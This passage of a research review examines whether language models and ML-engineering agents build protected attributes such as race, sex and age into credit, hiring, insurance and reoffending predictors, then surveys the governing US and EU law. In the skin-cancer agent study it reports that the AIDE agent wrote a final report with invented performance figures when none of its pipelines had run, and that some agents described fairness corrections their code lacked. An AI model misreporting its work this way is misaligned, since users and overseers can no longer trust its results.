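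One explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful about the forms of discrimination researchers study most. In the scoring functions that models wrote, Du and colleagues found less bias on gender and race than on age, income and insurance status, which earlier work had examined less. In their hiring tasks, most models favoured younger candidates. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that models treat some attributes, such as age, as protected only in certain contexts.

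This explains the gap between race and age better than the gap between race and sex. Sex discrimination is also well known, yet sex affected the output of 78 of GPT-4o's 100 income functions. This may be partly because the income prompt asks whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Men earn more than women on average, so sex helps predict the answer. In the credit task, where sex is less obviously relevant, its flip rate was only 0.21.

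Results from Rabbi and colleagues fit this account. Their tasks, such as granting awards or licences, give a model little factual reason to consider sex, and the flip rates for gender and race were within five percentage points of each other in all four models. But these models are older, so the difference may come from the models rather than the tasks.

Usefulness for prediction doesn't fully explain these choices, because average incomes in the United States also differ by race, yet GPT-4o almost never used race. The zero for region may have a different cause. Region in the income data means a person's native country, which has dozens of categories and is the United States for most people, so a model may drop it because it is awkward to use in a rule. That explanation fits race less well, because race has fewer categories than marital status, which GPT-4o used constantly. A learned tendency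 to avoid race seems the most plausible explanation, though one change of wording was enough to overcome it in COMPAS.

### Why race came back

Under the third wording, the flip rate for race in COMPAS rose from 0.07 to 0.80, far more than chance could produce. Chen and colleagues report the rise without explaining it, commenting only that the list of columns influenced GPT-4o more than its own first answer did. The second wording supplied the same list, so the list by itself can't have caused the increase.

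The third wording may have made the model less selective, because it replaces the instruction to pick only what is essential with a statement that the model "can decide which attributes to use". COMPAS has only eight columns, so a model under no pressure to be selective might use them all. This explanation could still be right even though the flip rate for sex fell from 0.74 to 0.58 at the same time, because a model can use a column without giving it much weight. When GPT-4o had to use every column in the credit task, sex affected the output of only 62 functions.

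The opening question may also have made GPT-4o more likely to choose race. Much of the writing about COMPAS concerns race, so a model asked what it needs to predict reoffending could easily answer "demographic factors" and then use the race column in the data. The same question about credit or income is more likely to produce answers about debts, jobs and education. This would explain why race rose only to 0.04 in the income task and why sex became less influential in all three tasks. GPT-4o's first answers would show whether it named race before it saw the list of attributes, but the paper doesn't include them.

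The 0.80 figure may also be wrong, given the other inconsistencies in the paper, although the text and the table agree on it. The paper says this wording "introduces fairness awareness", but the published template doesn't mention fairness. If the figure is right, asking a model to think about what it needs can lead it to include an attribute that it would otherwise have left out.

### Web search

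The researchers repeated the free-choice test on GPT-4o with web search switched on:

| Task and attribute | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Credit: sex | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Income: age | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Income: marital status | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Income: sex | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Income: race | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Income: region | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS: age | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS: sex | 0.74 | 0.48 |
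| COMPAS: race | 0.07 | 0.00 |

In COMPAS, the rate for age worsened and the rate for race improved, contrary to the text's statements that age "remains fully biased" and that race "remains at 0.00". The overall conclusion that web search made little difference also leaves out marital status, whose rate fell by 71 points.

In the credit task, search changed the flip rates of the ordinary columns more than that of the protected one. The rate rose from 0.26 to 1.00 for savings and from 0.38 to 1.00 for the checking account, and fell from 0.73 to 0.00 for loan purpose. Rates so close to 0 or 1 suggest that GPT-4o wrote nearly the same rule each time, perhaps because it kept finding the same advice online. If so, whether a protected attribute ends up in the code depends on which pages the search returns.

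A lower flip rate did not always mean less harm. In COMPAS, fewer functions failed the test for sex with search than without it, but more functions changed the answer for a large share of defendants. For age and sex in the income task, the share of people affected was generally slightly lower with search.

### Examples, reasoning and an auditor

Chen and colleagues then tried four ways to reduce bias, all starting from the free-choice wording. The first added three example functions that had passed the flip test. One left out the protected attribute, and the other two accepted it as an input without letting it change the result. The second was chain-of-thought prompting, which asked the model to explain which attributes it needed and which it should avoid as unnecessary. The third combined examples with written reasoning. In the fourth, one agent wrote the function, a second judged whether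 it was biased, and a third revised it up to five times.

| Task and attribute | Free choice | Examples | Reasoning | Examples with reasoning | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: sex | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Income: age | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Income: marital status | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Income: sex | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
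| Income: race | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Income: region | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS: age | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS: sex | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS: race | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(The text gives 0.11 instead of 0.21 for sex in COMPAS with reasoning, and says that region stayed at 0.00 in every setting.)

Reasoning alone nearly removed the influence of sex and marital status on the income functions but barely reduced the influence of age. GPT-4o apparently treated age as necessary for the task when it had to justify each attribute. The result for sex contrasts with that of Rabbi and colleagues, whose reasoning prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's flip rate for gender from 20.93% to 31.08%. They argue that step-by-step reasoning brings out a model's stereotypes. Their prompt only asked the model to consider the condition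 carefully "to ensure fairness", whereas the Glasgow prompt asked which attributes it could do without. That more specific question may explain the different results, but GPT-4o is also a newer and more capable model.

Examples with reasoning worked best of the four wordings, and the paper credits the reasoning. But the sample reasoning contains sentences such as "Sex is a protected attribute and is not necessary for this task", which give the model the same information as the fourth wording. That wording had already brought every rate to 0.00 without any examples, so the experiment can't show that the worked reasoning added anything.

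The three agents had a different advantage because they were working towards the same measure later used to grade them. After each revision, the researchers ran the flip test and told the auditing agent the share of people whose answer had changed. Most of the improvement came in the first rounds. Even with this feedback, age still affected 47 of the 100 income functions, perhaps because the auditor accepted it as a fair factor.

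### Flip rates beside inclusion rates

GPT-4o's 0.00 for race in the income task is not directly comparable to the 94% that Bui and colleagues report for Qwen2.5 Coder 32B. The 0.00 is a flip rate for rules, while the 94% is an inclusion rate for pipelines, which counts a column however few decisions it changes. The two measures can differ widely. If GPT-4o followed the first wording's instruction to use every column in the credit task, sex was an input to all 100 functions, an inclusion rate of 100%, but the flip rate was 0.62.

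An attribute can't change a function's answer unless the function uses it, so a flip rate sets a minimum for the inclusion rate of the same functions. A low flip rate doesn't show that few functions used the attribute. GPT-4o must have used age in at least 99 of its income functions, marital status in at least 93 and sex in at least 78. These minimums are as high as many of the inclusion rates for pipelines, even though the prompt asked only for essential attributes.

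The kind of code probably explains much of the difference between the two figures for race, since Qwen2.5 Coder 32B itself showed no significant use of race when it wrote rules for the same task. Bui and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues did not ask for pipelines, so neither experiment shows whether GPT-4o would also leave race out of a feature list.

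## Feature selectors and agents that build the whole pipeline

Bui et al. and Chen et al. mostly asked the model for a single program, and they gave it column names instead of data. Other systems give the language model a larger role in building a predictor. Some use it to rank columns or create new ones. Agents use a model to write a pipeline, run it, check its score and try again.

### Ranking columns by name

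Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, showed that a language model can pick useful features without seeing any rows of data. In their simplest method, the model scores one column at a time. For the German credit data, it receives a column's name, such as savings, and rates the column's importance in predicting credit risk from 0 to 1. The researchers then keep the highest-scoring columns, for example six of the 20, and train a predictor on them. They also tried asking the model to rank all the columns, and letting it add one column at a time while they told it how well each new set predicted.

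The tests of these methods used 14 small datasets, including German credit and COMPAS. Predictors trained on the features GPT-4 chose were about as accurate as those trained on features chosen by standard statistical methods, which, unlike GPT-4, examine the data. GPT-4 also did well on datasets published after its training data ended, so memory of well-known datasets can't fully explain the result. Larger models' scores generally agreed more closely with statistical measures of each column's importance.

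This makes it more plausible that models writing pipelines keep race and sex because those features look predictive, since GPT-4 could evidently judge predictive value from column names. But the main results cover only accuracy, not how often GPT-4 put race, sex or age among the best columns. Jeong and colleagues warn that models may have absorbed biases from their training text, which could make the resulting predictors work worse for some groups. They see no obvious way to build group fairness into the method, and suggest combining the method with statistical selection or human review.

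Asking the language model about each column separately may also favour protected attributes. Jeong and colleagues expect the score to reflect how well a column predicts on its own, not how much it adds to the other columns' predictions. Race could then score well because it correlates with income, even if it added nothing once income was in the table.

How much feature names matter seems to depend on the task. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026), a comparison on 18 datasets, found that meaningful names greatly improved a small Qwen model's choices when the task was to predict a number. The effect was smaller and varied between datasets when the task was to sort cases into classes, as in most credit and reoffending tasks.

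### Inventing new columns

A language model can also create features that the table doesn't contain. Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, built CAAFE to do this. It gives GPT-4 a description of the dataset, the column names and ten sample rows, and asks for Python code that adds useful columns or drops unnecessary ones. It then runs the code, trains a predictor on the changed table and keeps the change if the predictor improves on held-out data. CAAFE repeats this process ten times.

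CAAFE improved predictions on 11 of 14 datasets, and the average AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.822. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the German credit data, the AUC barely changed, from 0.7824 to 0.7832.

To show how bias could enter, Hollmann and colleagues made up a dataset with one input, a person's first name, and asked CAAFE to predict whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. In the six sample rows, Jack, Frank and Travis were doctors, and Anna, Laura and Sophia were nurses. GPT-4 created a column, `end_with_a`, that records whether the name ends in "a". The reason given in its comment was that such names "might be more common in females" and that there might be a gender bias in the two professions.

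The table had no column for sex, so GPT-4 built a proxy for it. None of the three ways of counting protected attributes in code would reliably catch such a proxy. In this case the comment revealed it, but only to a user who read the comment.

CAAFE's check on held-out data offers some protection when GPT-4 assumes a link that doesn't exist in the data, because the new column shouldn't improve predictions and the system will tend to drop it. If the link does exist, as in the made-up dataset, the check favours keeping the column. The check also accepts any average improvement above zero, so a column with no real value could pass by luck. Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that they used no statistical test. They advise people either not to use CAAFE on data with demographic information or to use it with great caution and check every new feature.

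### Two agents and a skin cancer dataset

Agents extend this loop to the whole pipeline, but their developers rarely check them for fairness. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 such systems. All 23 papers reported how well the finished predictors performed, but only one evaluated fairness, and none systematically scored the agents' individual decisions, such as which features to use.

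In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) looked at both the finished predictors and the code. They asked two agents to build a classifier that distinguishes malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. One agent, AIDE, was the original winner on MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark made from 75 data science competitions. The other, Amazon's MLZero, builds its predictors with AutoGluon, a library that automates much of the training.

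The training data had more than 17,000 images and a `skin_tone` column that classified skin by its response to ultraviolet light. Richter and colleagues renamed and shuffled the columns and removed web links to make it harder for the agents to reuse memorized solutions. They tested the finished classifiers on 656 images from another collection, balanced between light and dark skin.

Each agent worked from one of four instructions, each of which added to the one before:

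1. The basic instruction came from a dermatologist who wanted a classifier and said nothing about fairness.
2. The hint added "Be fair towards skin tone."
3. The metric version asked for a minimal gap in AUC between light and dark skin, without a loss of overall performance.
4. The methods version suggested techniques, such as giving some groups more weight in training.

The researchers ran each agent seven times per instruction, 56 runs in total. Each run had up to 20 steps, each lasting at most an hour. MLZero used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and AIDE combined GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and the reasoning model o4-mini.

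### What the instructions changed in the code

| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | never used the skin-tone column | about half the pipelines used skin tone as a feature |
| Hint | never used the skin-tone column | used skin tone as a feature, and reweighted malignant and benign cases |
| Metric | 3 of 7 measured fairness across skin tones and tried to improve it | much the same as with the hint, but two reported AUC for each group |
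| Methods | all 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 reweighted the skin-tone groups |

With the basic instruction, the two agents treated the same column differently even though both used GPT-4.1. The software around the model may explain this. Programmers who write an image classifier from scratch normally load only the pictures and their labels, so AIDE could leave out `skin_tone` without considering it. AutoGluon can train on pictures and table columns together, so handing over the whole table is easy. If this explanation is right, the same language model could keep or drop a protected attribute depending on the tool it works with. However, AIDE also used two other models, and seven runs per instruction is a small sample. If AIDE used the column 20% of the time, there would still be about a 4% chance that none of 14 runs used it.

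Neither agent added a fairness check in response to the hint. AIDE still ignored the skin tone column, so its pipelines couldn't compare results for light and dark skin. MLZero used skin tone as an ordinary predictor and gave more weight to one of the two diagnoses, regardless of the patient's skin tone. That weighting can help when malignant cases are rare, but it doesn't specifically help patients with dark skin.

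The more detailed instructions had a large effect on AIDE and a much smaller one on MLZero. With the metric version, three of AIDE's seven pipelines used skin tone to measure and correct the predictor, and with the methods version all seven did. So the dermatologist in this scenario would have needed to know how to measure the problem, and preferably how to correct it, before asking.

Every instruction required a function that takes a folder of new images and returns a probability for each. The function receives no skin-tone column, which may also have been a problem for some of MLZero's pipelines. A predictor trained with that column would have to predict without it or fill in a value, and the paper doesn't explain how the pipelines handled this.

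### Why the gap stayed

Richter and colleagues measured fairness as the gap in AUC between the skin-tone groups with the best and worst results. The detailed instructions did not meaningfully narrow this gap for either agent, even though AIDE's code changed.

The researchers inspected the pipelines' intermediate results and found that the AUC for the darkest skin was often close to chance. The usual correction was to give more weight to images of the rarer skin tones. If a training set has nine images of light skin for every image of dark skin, reweighting can make each dark-skin image count nine times as much, but it adds no new examples of malignant lesions on dark skin. If the predictor can't learn what distinguishes those lesions from the few examples it has, reweighting won't help much.

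Richter and colleagues compared the agents with three pipelines written by experts, which used a fairly small neural network, and with the judgments of three dermatologists. The human solutions were more accurate and fairer than the agents' pipelines, so the task was not impossible. Every group of agent pipelines had an AUC at least 0.10 below that of the dermatologists.

The fairest expert pipeline differed from the agents' in two ways that might explain its advantage. Its developers had removed duplicate and poor images from the training data. They also chose which version of the predictor to keep by balancing the fairness gap against overall AUC. Agents of this kind normally choose between candidate pipelines by predictive performance, so they can reject a pipeline that contains a fairness correction in favor of one with a higher overall score and a larger gap. The study didn't test these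 explanations separately.

An agent's report had to be checked against its code. Early in the experiment, a bug in AIDE prevented many of its scripts from running. In some runs no pipeline ran successfully, but AIDE still wrote a final report with invented performance figures. The researchers had to fix the agent before they could evaluate it.

### What skin lesions can show about loans

The experiment shows that an agent given a vague request for fairness can write code with no fairness check, and that adding a correction doesn't guarantee a fairer predictor. Both problems could easily occur with credit or hiring data. But we can't infer from the study how often an agent would use race or sex to predict default.

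A photograph shows skin tone whether or not the table has a column for it. Leaving out the column therefore hides little from the predictor and makes it harder to check whether the predictor works for all skin tones. Doctors may also have good reasons to consider skin tone, since a lesion can look different on light and dark skin. In lending, by contrast, the main concern is often that the predictor will lower a whole group's scores because of past patterns.

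The AUC gap could miss this kind of harm. The AUC for women depends only on how the predictor ranks women who repaid against women who defaulted. Suppose a lender's predictor subtracts ten points from every woman's score. The order of the women stays the same, so their AUC doesn't change, and neither does the gap between their AUC and men's. But if the cut-off is 60, a woman whose score drops from 65 to 55 loses the loan. A study of agents in lending would also need to compare approval rates or error rates at the cut-off.

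### Agents with a fairness goal on tabular data

*LLM-based Code Evaluation for Fairness*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes a benchmark closer to lending and hiring. Its tasks come from datasets common in fairness research, including the German credit data and the income data. The agents had to train a predictor and reduce a stated form of unfairness, such as a difference in error rates, while keeping accuracy high.

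Between 51.4% and 86.2% of runs produced a final answer, depending on the task. The agents generally did worse than strong human solutions and rarely beat a naive baseline.

For some tasks the goal was to improve disparate impact, the ratio of two groups' rates of favourable predictions, where 1 means equal rates. The best published results are 1.13 for the German credit data, 1.02 for another credit dataset and 0.97 for the income data. The agents came close in many runs on the two credit datasets but not on the income data. Accuracy stayed fairly steady across runs while disparate impact varied a lot, so nobody could have identified the fairer predictors from accuracy alone.

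The benchmark also compares each agent's reasoning with its code. Sometimes the agent mentioned a correction in its reasoning but left it out of the program. In other cases it added a correction but measured only overall accuracy, so its results couldn't show whether the correction had worked. Conversely, one program used two fairness measures that the agent's plan hadn't mentioned. Sun and colleagues found a similar mismatch in decision rules.

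Language models did much of this grading. The researchers chose Google's Gemma because its scores were the most consistent when it graded the same work repeatedly, while some alternatives varied widely. They also report that the models' scores for code agreed well overall with an automatic code checker. Neither test shows how often Gemma would agree with a human expert, and the abstract gives no counts for the different kinds of mismatch. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are.

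### No known test of the current frontier models

These tasks are also unsuitable for measuring what an agent does when nobody mentions fairness, because they include fairness goals. So are *FML-bench* (2025), in which agents try to improve a method for reducing bias on COMPAS, and the evaluation of *FairAgent* (2025), a system for building fairer predictors. *AgentFairBench* (2026) covers hiring and lending, but its agents make the decisions themselves instead of choosing features for a predictor.

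As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of which columns Claude Fable 5, GPT-6, Gemini 4 or their successors select for credit, hiring, insurance or reoffending data under a neutral prompt. There also appears to be no such test of agents with any model. The newest models in the closest experiments are:

| Experiment | Task | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | pipelines, neutral prompt | GPT-5 Mini, Qwen3 30B, Qwen3 Coder 30B |
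| Sun and colleagues | scoring rules, no mention of fairness | Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B |
| Chen and colleagues | decision rules, free choice of columns | GPT-4o, an unspecified Gemini |
| Richter and colleagues | agents, skin images, basic instruction | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini |

GPT-5 Mini, which had an inclusion rate of 79.3%, is the closest available comparison for current commercial models, but it is a small model from August 2025 and was not run as an agent.

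It is unclear from the older results whether the rate has since risen or fallen. Stronger models may know more about discrimination law and be more likely to warn the user or leave out a column without being asked. But they may also be better at recognising predictive columns, as the larger models in *LLM-Select* were, and that could lead them to keep race or sex more consistently.

Working as an agent could also raise or lower the rate at which a model includes protected columns. An agent can run the pipeline with and without a protected column and compare the scores. If the column adds nothing, the agent has a reason to drop it that a model seeing only column names lacks. If the column improves the score, a search guided by accuracy will tend to keep it. The inclusion rate would then depend partly on the bank's or employer's records, so a single rate would be less informative for an agent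 than for a model that never sees the data.

Richter and colleagues plan to test agents that use frontier models on a wider range of high-stakes tasks and to separate the effect of the language model from that of the agent's design.

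## What the law allows in credit, hiring, insurance, sentencing and admissions

The experiments count every use of a protected attribute as a fault, but whether the law allows its use depends on the type of decision. In the United States, lenders may not score applicants by race or sex but may use age under certain conditions. Health insurers may charge older customers more, and many courts use risk scores that treat youth as a risk factor. Bui and colleagues took their list of protected attributes from fairness research, so it doesn't show which uses are unlawful.

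Anti-discrimination laws apply to whoever makes the decision, such as a bank or an employer. The legal problem begins when a lender uses a predictor to decide who gets a loan, not when a language model includes "sex" in a feature list or a researcher trains the predictor on an old public dataset.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, for example by lowering every woman's score. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that hurts one group more than others without sufficient justification. In the leading disparate impact case, Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones, and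 the company couldn't show that the requirements measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that this violated the law even if the company did not intend to discriminate.

*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes how a disparate-impact case proceeds. The plaintiff first identifies a specific policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. The defendant can respond that the business needs the policy. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

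Using race as a feature raises a question of disparate treatment. Using zip code instead normally raises only a question of disparate impact, unless someone chose it to sort people by race. The experiments on generated code measured explicit use of protected attributes, so their results mainly concern disparate treatment.

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Federal agencies have since narrowed their rules on unequal results, but the bans on using race and sex as inputs remain.

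### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars creditors from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with a few legal exceptions.

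Under the official commentary, which the CFPB revised in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only prohibited characteristic that a credit scoring system may use as a variable. A pipeline with race or sex in its feature list therefore can't lawfully score US loan applicants, even if training gives that feature a very small weight.

The ban also covers some attempts to make a predictor fairer. Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer`, which sets separate cut-offs for men and women, would require the lender to consider each applicant's sex. The law is less clear about corrections that use sex only during training, because the finished predictor doesn't take sex as an input but the lender has still used it to shape the scores.

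A US lender could not lawfully use the column in the original German credit data that merges sex with marital status. The law bars creditors from discriminating on either basis, and they must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. The foreign-worker column is less clear-cut. A lender may consider immigration status, and refusing credit because someone isn't a US citizen doesn't automatically count as discrimination by national origin.

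#### When a lender may use age

Regulation B allows age as a predictor in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The main restriction is that applicants aged 62 or over must score at least as well on age as any younger group. If a scorecard gives 5 points to people under 30 and 20 points to people aged 45 to 61, it must give at least 20 to people aged 62 or over. The lender must also validate the system on its own data, often enough to show that it still predicts repayment.

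Nothing in a typical generated pipeline enforces the age restriction. A simple logistic regression gives age a single weight, so it complies if scores rise with age and fails if they fall. A random forest can raise scores until middle age and lower them afterwards, if the training data show that pattern. The feature list is the same in each case, so someone has to examine the trained predictor to find out whether it uses age lawfully.

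The rules are stricter for a system that doesn't meet the statistical criteria. The regulation calls such a system "judgmental" and lets the lender consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness. For example, a lender may not deduct points just because an applicant is 60, but it may ask how soon the applicant will retire in order to judge whether their income will last until they have repaid the loan.

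When a language model writes an if-statement that assigns points to each age group, it makes up the points instead of deriving them from repayment records. A lender that used such a rule would probably break the law, although a trained pipeline that used age could be lawful. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, age affected the decisions of 94 of the 100 credit functions that GPT-4o wrote when it could choose columns freely. US lenders could lawfully use few of those functions to decide loan applications. For age in credit, the if-statement task can therefore be legally riskier than the pipeline task, even though models include protected attributes more often in pipelines.

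#### Where a lender would get a race column

Most lenders have no race column to give a language model. As Kumar and colleagues explain, Regulation B generally bars creditors from asking applicants about race or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders to collect and report this information so that regulators can look for discrimination. Other lenders may collect it to test their own compliance, provided applicants can decline to answer. Few do, possibly because they fear creating evidence against themselves.

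A lender that collects these data for a self-test may use them only for that purpose. A mortgage lender's records are among the most likely places for a code generator to find a real race column, but the lender may not use it to judge creditworthiness.

#### The 2026 change on unequal results

From 1977, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its results. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues described a general consensus that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered disparate impact, although the Supreme Court had never decided the question. The CFPB has now taken the opposite position, and its amended rule applies to neutral criteria only if they are proxies designed or applied with the intention of helping or harming people based on protected characteristics.

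A language model might keep zip code in a credit pipeline because it seems to predict default. Under the amended rule, this isn't discrimination if nobody at the bank means to disadvantage any group, even if the pipeline rejects far more Black applicants than white ones. For inputs other than age, federal credit regulation now closely resembles fairness through unawareness, except that it also prohibits deliberately using proxies.

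A court may overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026 to challenge it. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on July 21. The parties will file arguments until January 12, 2027, and an appeal is likely whoever wins. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this Act does cover disparate impact.

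Lenders can run special purpose credit programs for groups that would otherwise be unable to get credit. Under the same CFPB rule, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs.

### Hiring and promotion

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (U.S. Code *§ 2000e–2*) bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin in hiring, firing, pay and other conditions of work. It would therefore cover a performance predictor that an employer used to choose whom to hire or promote.

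Predictive accuracy doesn't justify using these attributes. An employer can defend a neutral test that has a disparate impact by showing that the test is related to the job and meets a business necessity, but the statute doesn't allow that defence for intentional discrimination. A good motive isn't a defence either. In UAW v. Johnson Controls (1991), a battery maker had excluded fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination because the policy explicitly classified workers by sex.

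The law makes a narrow exception for jobs in which sex, religion or national origin is a genuine occupational qualification. The exception doesn't cover race, and a general performance score wouldn't qualify for it.

Title VII also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. If a court treated a predictor's output as a test score, separate cut-offs for men and women would be unlawful even if they made error rates more equal.

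#### Age at work

Different rules apply to age. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only people aged 40 or over, according to Counsel Stack's *Age limits*. The U.S. Department of Transportation reproduces the Act's exceptions, which cover jobs in which age is a genuine qualification and decisions based on reasonable factors other than age. An employer can therefore consider experience, even though older workers usually have more of it.

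The Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones, as the Supreme Court held in General Dynamics v. Cline (2004). A model that raises scores with age would therefore be lawful under the Act, while one that lowers someone's score for being 55 would normally violate it. The same pipeline code can produce either model. Some states also protect workers under 40 from age discrimination.

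#### When a small weight matters

Suppose an employer's predictor gives a protected column so little weight that it changes the decision for only 4 of 1,000 applicants. The legal result may depend on whether the column contains age or sex.

Under Gross v. FBL Financial Services (2009), a worker claiming age discrimination must prove that the employer would have decided differently if not for their age. The flip test checks for almost the same thing, so normally only the four applicants whose decisions changed could meet that standard.

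For race and sex, Title VII has a less demanding standard. A plaintiff can succeed by showing that the attribute was "a motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it avoids paying damages but has still broken the law. This standard is closer to what the inclusion rate measures, since an attribute can count without determining the outcome. It is uncertain whether courts would treat a tiny weight in a statistical model as a motivating factor.

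#### Unequal results at work

Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it. *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025), from the law firm Venable, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) closed most complaints that relied only on disparate impact. According to Employment Law Worldview, the Justice Department issued an opinion in June 2026 that disparate-impact liability conflicts with equal protection and that courts should read Title VII more narrowly.

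These steps don't change the statute. The law firm Ogletree points out that workers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases. As of July 2026, the EEOC also planned to withdraw its Uniform Guidelines. Employers would then lose an official way to show that a selection test is valid, but would still be liable for unjustified disparate impact. The guidelines are also the source of the four-fifths rule, which Chen and colleagues used to set the upper limit for their flip-rate threshold.

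Some state laws go further. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. City isn't a protected class under federal law, but a performance predictor that relied on it could still have an unlawful disparate impact if the cities differed in racial makeup.

### Insurance

Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers that sell health plans to individuals and small employers may vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, location, and whether the plan covers one person or a family. Age can raise a 64-year-old's premium to at most three times a 21-year-old's, and tobacco use can raise a premium by at most 50%.

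Race, sex and body mass index aren't on the list, so an insurer can't use them to set these premiums. Bui and colleagues counted body mass index as an ordinary column in their insurance task. A model that dropped age and kept body mass index would therefore score better in their experiment than one that did the opposite, but it would write a less lawful tool for setting these premiums.

Even with the permitted columns, an insurer setting premiums would have to do more than include them as features. Average medical costs rise with age by more than a factor of three, so a predictor trained on past costs would tend to exceed the limit on how much premiums can vary by age. Insurers may use location only through rating areas that each state defines, while the dataset divides the whole country into four regions. The limits on premiums wouldn't apply if an insurer used the same predictor only to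 forecast its total costs.

States can set stricter rules. New York and Vermont don't let insurers vary premiums by age in these markets. State rules differ more in other kinds of insurance. California has barred insurers from using sex to set car insurance prices since 2019, and Hawaii bars both sex and age, but many other states allow both. Life insurers in most states may charge men and women different prices. Colorado prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics.

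A 2004 European Union directive required equal treatment of men and women in insurance but let member states permit different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged this exception. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2011 because it had no time limit and therefore conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment.

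Since the ruling took effect on December 21, 2012, EU insurers have had to charge men and women the same premium for the same new policy, even if their average risks differ. The ruling didn't affect the use of age. According to guidance from the European Commission, insurers may still use sex to estimate their overall costs or set aside reserves, so a sex column can be lawful in an internal forecast but not in setting an individual's price.

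### Sentencing and pretrial release

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies when a government makes decisions about people. Courts examine the use of race most strictly and almost never accept it. Governments need a very persuasive reason to classify people by sex, but only a rational one to classify them by age. These standards help explain why criminal risk tools often use age, sometimes use sex and leave out race.

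The Supreme Court has strongly condemned predicting danger from race. In Buck v. Davis (2017), it ruled for a Texas death-row prisoner whose own lawyer had called a psychologist who testified that being Black made a defendant more likely to be violent in future. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law punishes people for what they do, not who they are. The case was about the lawyer's poor performance, not a statistical tool, but the ruling makes a risk score that uses race hard to defend. A generated pipeline that uses race to predict reoffending would include an attribute that even COMPAS, a much-criticised risk tool, leaves out.

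In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the use of sex in his COMPAS risk score violated his right to due process. He had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The trial judge, who had seen a COMPAS report rating him a high risk, sentenced him to six years in prison.

The court rejected this argument. Men reoffend more often than women, so a score that ignores sex would tend to overestimate the risk from women. The court accepted that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex in choosing the sentence. It also barred judges from using these scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and required every report to include warnings about the tool's limitations.

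Loomis is a narrow precedent because it binds only Wisconsin courts and the defendant didn't claim an equal protection violation, the more obvious ground for challenging the use of sex. The federal prison system's risk tool, PATTERN, also has separate versions for men and women. By contrast, Congress requires the US Sentencing Commission to keep its guidelines entirely neutral on race, sex and national origin. Whether a risk score may use sex therefore depends on the court and the decision being made.

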